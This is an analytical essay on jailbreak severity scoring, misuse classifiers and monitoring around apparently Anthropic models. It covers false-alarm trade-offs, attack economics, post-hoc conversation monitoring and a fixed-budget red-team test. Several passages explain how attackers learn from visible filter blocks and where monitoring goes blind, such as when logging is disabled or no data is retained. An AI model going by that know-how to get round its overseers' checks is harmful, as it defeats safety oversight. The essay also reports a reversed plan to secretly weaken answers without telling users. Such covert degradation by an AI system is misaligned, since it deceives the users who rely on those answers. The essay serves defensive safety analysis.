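The June dispute was partly about severity, which companies and governments had no common way to measure. Anthropic began drafting a shared scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It also opened a HackerOne programme for reporting cybersecurity jailbreaks and started setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock.

Anthropic's draft adds up scores on four criteria to place a jailbreak on a scale from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), with each level several times as serious as the one below:

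| Criterion | What raises the score |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker gets well beyond what existing tools offer |
| Breadth | The same technique works for many offensive tasks |
| Ease of weaponisation | Turning the technique into an attack takes little skill or effort |
| Discoverability | The technique is public or easy to find |

If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak counts as informational. Reviewers can raise the calculated level if they think it understates the danger, but they can't lower it.

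According to Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, other models could do everything Fable 5 had done, so the capability gain would be zero or close to it. The criterion is sensible because a jailbreak that reveals only what a free tool already offers does little harm, though a reader might reasonably be wary of a scale on which the company that drafted it comes out well.

By this measure of capability gain, the same attack can also become more or less dangerous over time. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. In December 2021, the jailbreak would have been severe if no other tool could have found the flaw. Today every scanner detects it, so the same jailbreak would score zero. Old jailbreaks can therefore lose their value without anyone fixing them, as other tools gain the same abilities. But each new model has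 new abilities that a jailbreak could unlock, so new jailbreaks can become more valuable at the same time.

### The September update

In September Anthropic replaced Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 as its leading public model and loosened the cybersecurity filter. Anthropic's announcement, *Made with Fable 5.1*, says that the new safeguards produce 60% fewer false alarms. It also says that users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, can expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. The two figures measure different things, because interventions include correct flags as well as false alarms.

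Part of the reduction in false alarms came from changing the rules. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for software vulnerabilities, though still not to write code that exploits them. Less than three months earlier, in June, getting Fable 5 to find vulnerabilities had counted as a jailbreak and helped bring on export controls. Anthropic argues that finding vulnerabilities helps defenders more than attackers, and that may well be right. But changing the rules reduces false alarms without making the classifier better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

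The 60% cut in false alarms is relative to "the previous safeguards on Fable 5", presumably the July ones, which flagged more harmless coding than the June ones had. Some of the improvement therefore probably just reversed the increase that came with the July repair. It can't all have been that, since the new model also has fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch, according to Anthropic's system card. If both comparisons measure the same thing, the July safeguards raised less than 2.5 times as many false alarms as the June ones, because a 60% cut from 2.5 times the June level would only have brought them back to that level.

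The card also says that the company chose a wider safety margin because Fable 5.1 is better at hacking, and that the filter still triggers more often than the one on Opus 5. Tests by two outside organisations and automated attacks by the security company Gray Swan turned up no critical jailbreak. Harmless users, attackers and the model's own abilities were all pulling on the same filter. (The biology filter had loosened a month earlier.)

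Customers also influence the outcome. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, says that users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of these safeguards. A developer whose filter repairs keep adding false alarms will lose honest users to competitors, so it can't continue that way indefinitely.

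### When an attack is worth finding

Suppose an attack costs $C$ to find, is worth $v$ a day to the attacker, and works for $T$ days before the developer repairs it. It pays if

$$vT>C$$

Suppose an attack takes $3,000 of work to find and earns $200 a day. It breaks even after 15 days, so if the developer repairs the flaw in 10, the attacker loses $1,000. Quick retraining can therefore discourage attacks even if the next one is no harder to find. This reasoning works best for fraud and other crimes that need a steady income. It works less well for someone who wants one dangerous answer, because they may need the attack to work only once.

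Anthropic needed at most 18 days from the export order to the new classifier, and spent part of that time reviewing evidence with the government. Google took years to redesign Perspective. When a filter's weights are public, a repaired version protects only those who install it, so an attack may keep working elsewhere for a long time.

Finding an attack has become harder in some ways and easier in others. Bounty participants typically needed tens of hours to find a serious weakness in Anthropic's weapons classifiers, but automated attackers such as Anvil can search far faster. Developers can run the same software before release and fix what it finds. This gives them an advantage if they have more computing power than the attackers, but a smaller one if a single missed weakness is enough for an attack to succeed.

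Sharing an attack divides the effort behind it among everyone who uses it, but the attack also tends to stop working sooner, as happened to the Twitter users whose code became public. A jailbreak is easier to keep secret than a hateful code because no other person has to understand it. The draft severity scale gives a jailbreak a lower discoverability score if the person who found it reports it in confidence. Publishing the jailbreak would help other developers check their filters, but it would also let attackers use it before every developer had fixed theirs.

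### Visible and hidden safeguards

An attacker who can see when a filter triggers can change the request and try again. 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that when Anthropic tried using Claude's assessments of its own conversations to block attacks as they happened, attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%. The article says the drop was limited because attackers could learn from each block what had given them away.

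Hiding the filter's decisions would take away that feedback. Anthropic planned to do this when it launched Fable 5, though only for requests from people developing frontier language models, not for hacking. According to the system card, as quoted by thezvi in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic would make the model's help less effective, for example by altering the prompt or adjusting the model's internal activity, without switching to another model or telling the user. The company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

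*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* describes outrage throughout the AI community outside Anthropic, partly because the company was withholding its model's latest abilities specifically from AI researchers. The target stated in the system card, however, was narrower than AI research in general. Anthropic soon reversed the decision. According to Tech Jack Solutions, visible fallbacks, with refusal codes that software can read, were introduced on June 11, two days after launch.

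Secrecy also hurts the defender. A user who gets a deliberately weakened answer can't tell that it was weakened, so false alarms go unreported and never become training data for the next version. Independent testers would also unknowingly measure a weakened model, much as researchers unknowingly measured a changed one when Google retrained Perspective without announcing it. Secrecy seems to do more harm than good when a filter is wrong as often as these can be.

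Developers can also limit feedback by limiting access. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes security tools that give users only a finished product, such as an alert or a patch for a vulnerability. Attackers have much less to experiment with when they can't converse with the model directly, though defenders can't ask it for anything else either.

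### Monitoring after the fact

Checking conversations afterwards avoids much of the problem. The user gets an ordinary answer, and an attacker who triggers the check learns nothing from it. Claude's self-assessments, which Anthropic described in October, work this way. Zhang and colleagues explain that Claude records whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, and adds a sentence on the reasons. The conversation is already in the model's working memory, so the assessment takes little extra computing, under 2% according to 凤凰网.

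At a 1% false alarm rate on Claude Fable 5, the check's detection rate was 78% overall and 94% for high-priority conversations. These rates measure only its agreement with a stronger classifier, so an attack that fools both doesn't count as a miss.

A 1% false alarm rate would also be far too high for blocking. If 1,000 conversations in a million are harmful, only about 7% of flags are correct. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic therefore groups flags by organisation every day and sends accounts with several high-priority flags to its safety team. If the team reviewed every account with at least three flags and errors were independent, it would review an innocent account with 20 conversations about 0.1% of the time and an account with five harmful conversations about 93% of the time. In practice errors aren't independent. A toxicologist, for example, may set off the same false alarm every day.

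The 凤凰网 article also describes a test relevant to whether filters learn only what developers show them. Anthropic removed all examples of cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data, and the model still found these kinds of misuse almost as well as before, catching more than 80% of fraud. Across four sizes of model, the share of violations found rose from about 16% for the smallest to 96% for the largest. A large language model has already learned about fraud in earlier training, so leaving it out of this one stage doesn't make it truly unfamiliar. This earlier learning is also the practical advantage of using such a model as the filter.

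Zhang and colleagues report that the system has helped improve Anthropic's other classifiers. They don't explain how in detail, but it probably supplies real examples of what those classifiers miss in ordinary traffic, which users' complaints rarely reveal. 凤凰网 reports that in one case the system found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single customer, and Anthropic sent the evidence to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

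Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives partial evidence of which models attackers use. It describes notable operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. All but one used Claude's Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models. The exception was an attempt to copy the abilities of a Fable or Mythos-class model. Strong filters on Fable 5 may have pushed attackers towards other models, but Fable 5 was available to the public for only about nine weeks of those nine months, and the report includes only operations that Anthropic noticed.

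Defenders can't review conversations that weren't recorded. Constantin reports that the setting that turned off Anthropic's weapons filters for its contractors' chats also turned off the logging of flagged traffic, so finding an attack later would have meant going back through the raw transcripts. Privacy agreements can create a similar gap. Anthropic normally keeps Fable traffic for 30 days, but in September it let eligible companies use the model with no data retained until a new monitoring system was ready. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* that this system entered public testing in November and looks for misuse spread across many requests while the data stay in the customer's own cloud. By default, the customer does any human review. This should work well against a rogue employee or a stolen password, but much less well if the customer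 is the attacker.

### Holding back the next model

On November 30 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes him as saying that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) presents the pause as a way for safeguards to keep up with development.

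A social media company can't ask people to stop writing while it retrains its filter, but a model developer can delay releasing the abilities that make an attack worthwhile. The pause also suggests that filters can improve and still fall behind, because the required standard rises with each model. Within three months of reporting no critical jailbreak of Fable 5.1, Anthropic judged that its classifiers weren't good enough for what came next. It hasn't published the standard, so outsiders can't tell how large the gap is or when the company has closed it.

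In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes laws that would require testing, auditing and outside evaluators working inside AI companies. Anthropic has already given several organisations, including the evaluation group METR, access similar to an employee's. Such evaluators could run a test to help determine whether attacks are coming to require more resources.

### Repeating the test at a fixed budget

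The test would give attackers the same amount of money after every major retraining and count the distinct weaknesses they found. It would also need to keep old filters and old attackers, because otherwise a better filter and a better attacker could cancel each other out. People can't stay as they were in January, but an automated attacker can. Here are some invented costs per weakness found:

| | January's attacker | July's attacker |
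|---|---|---|
| January's filter | $3,000 | $1,000 |
| July's filter | $6,000 | $2,000 |

In this example, retraining doubled the cost of an attack for both attackers, as supporters would predict. Attackers still gained, because their own progress cut the cost to a third. July's attacker pays $2,000 against the new filter, less than the $3,000 January's attacker paid against the old one. If July's attacker instead paid $1,000 against either filter, the sceptics would be right, because the new filter would stop the old attacks without slowing a newer attacker.

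Anthropic's launch tests for Fable 5 included something similar. An automated attacker had 400 turns to complete a short hacking task, and could restart or go back when the filter blocked it. Fable 5 resisted better than the company's earlier public models. But both the models and their filters differed, and most of the tasks were simple.

In a fair series, every filter would also have to flag the same share of harmless traffic. Otherwise, a repair like July's could look like progress simply because the filter blocked more. The list of forbidden tasks would have to stay the same too, since September's rule change turned some successful attacks into permitted uses.

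The budget would need to be large. If two filters were equally strong and attackers found 30 weaknesses in total, the split would still be 20 to 10 or more uneven about 10% of the time. Red teamers found only 21 serious weaknesses across the four weapons systems that Cunningham and colleagues compared, so a useful series would probably need automated attackers, with people checking that each reported weakness was real and new.
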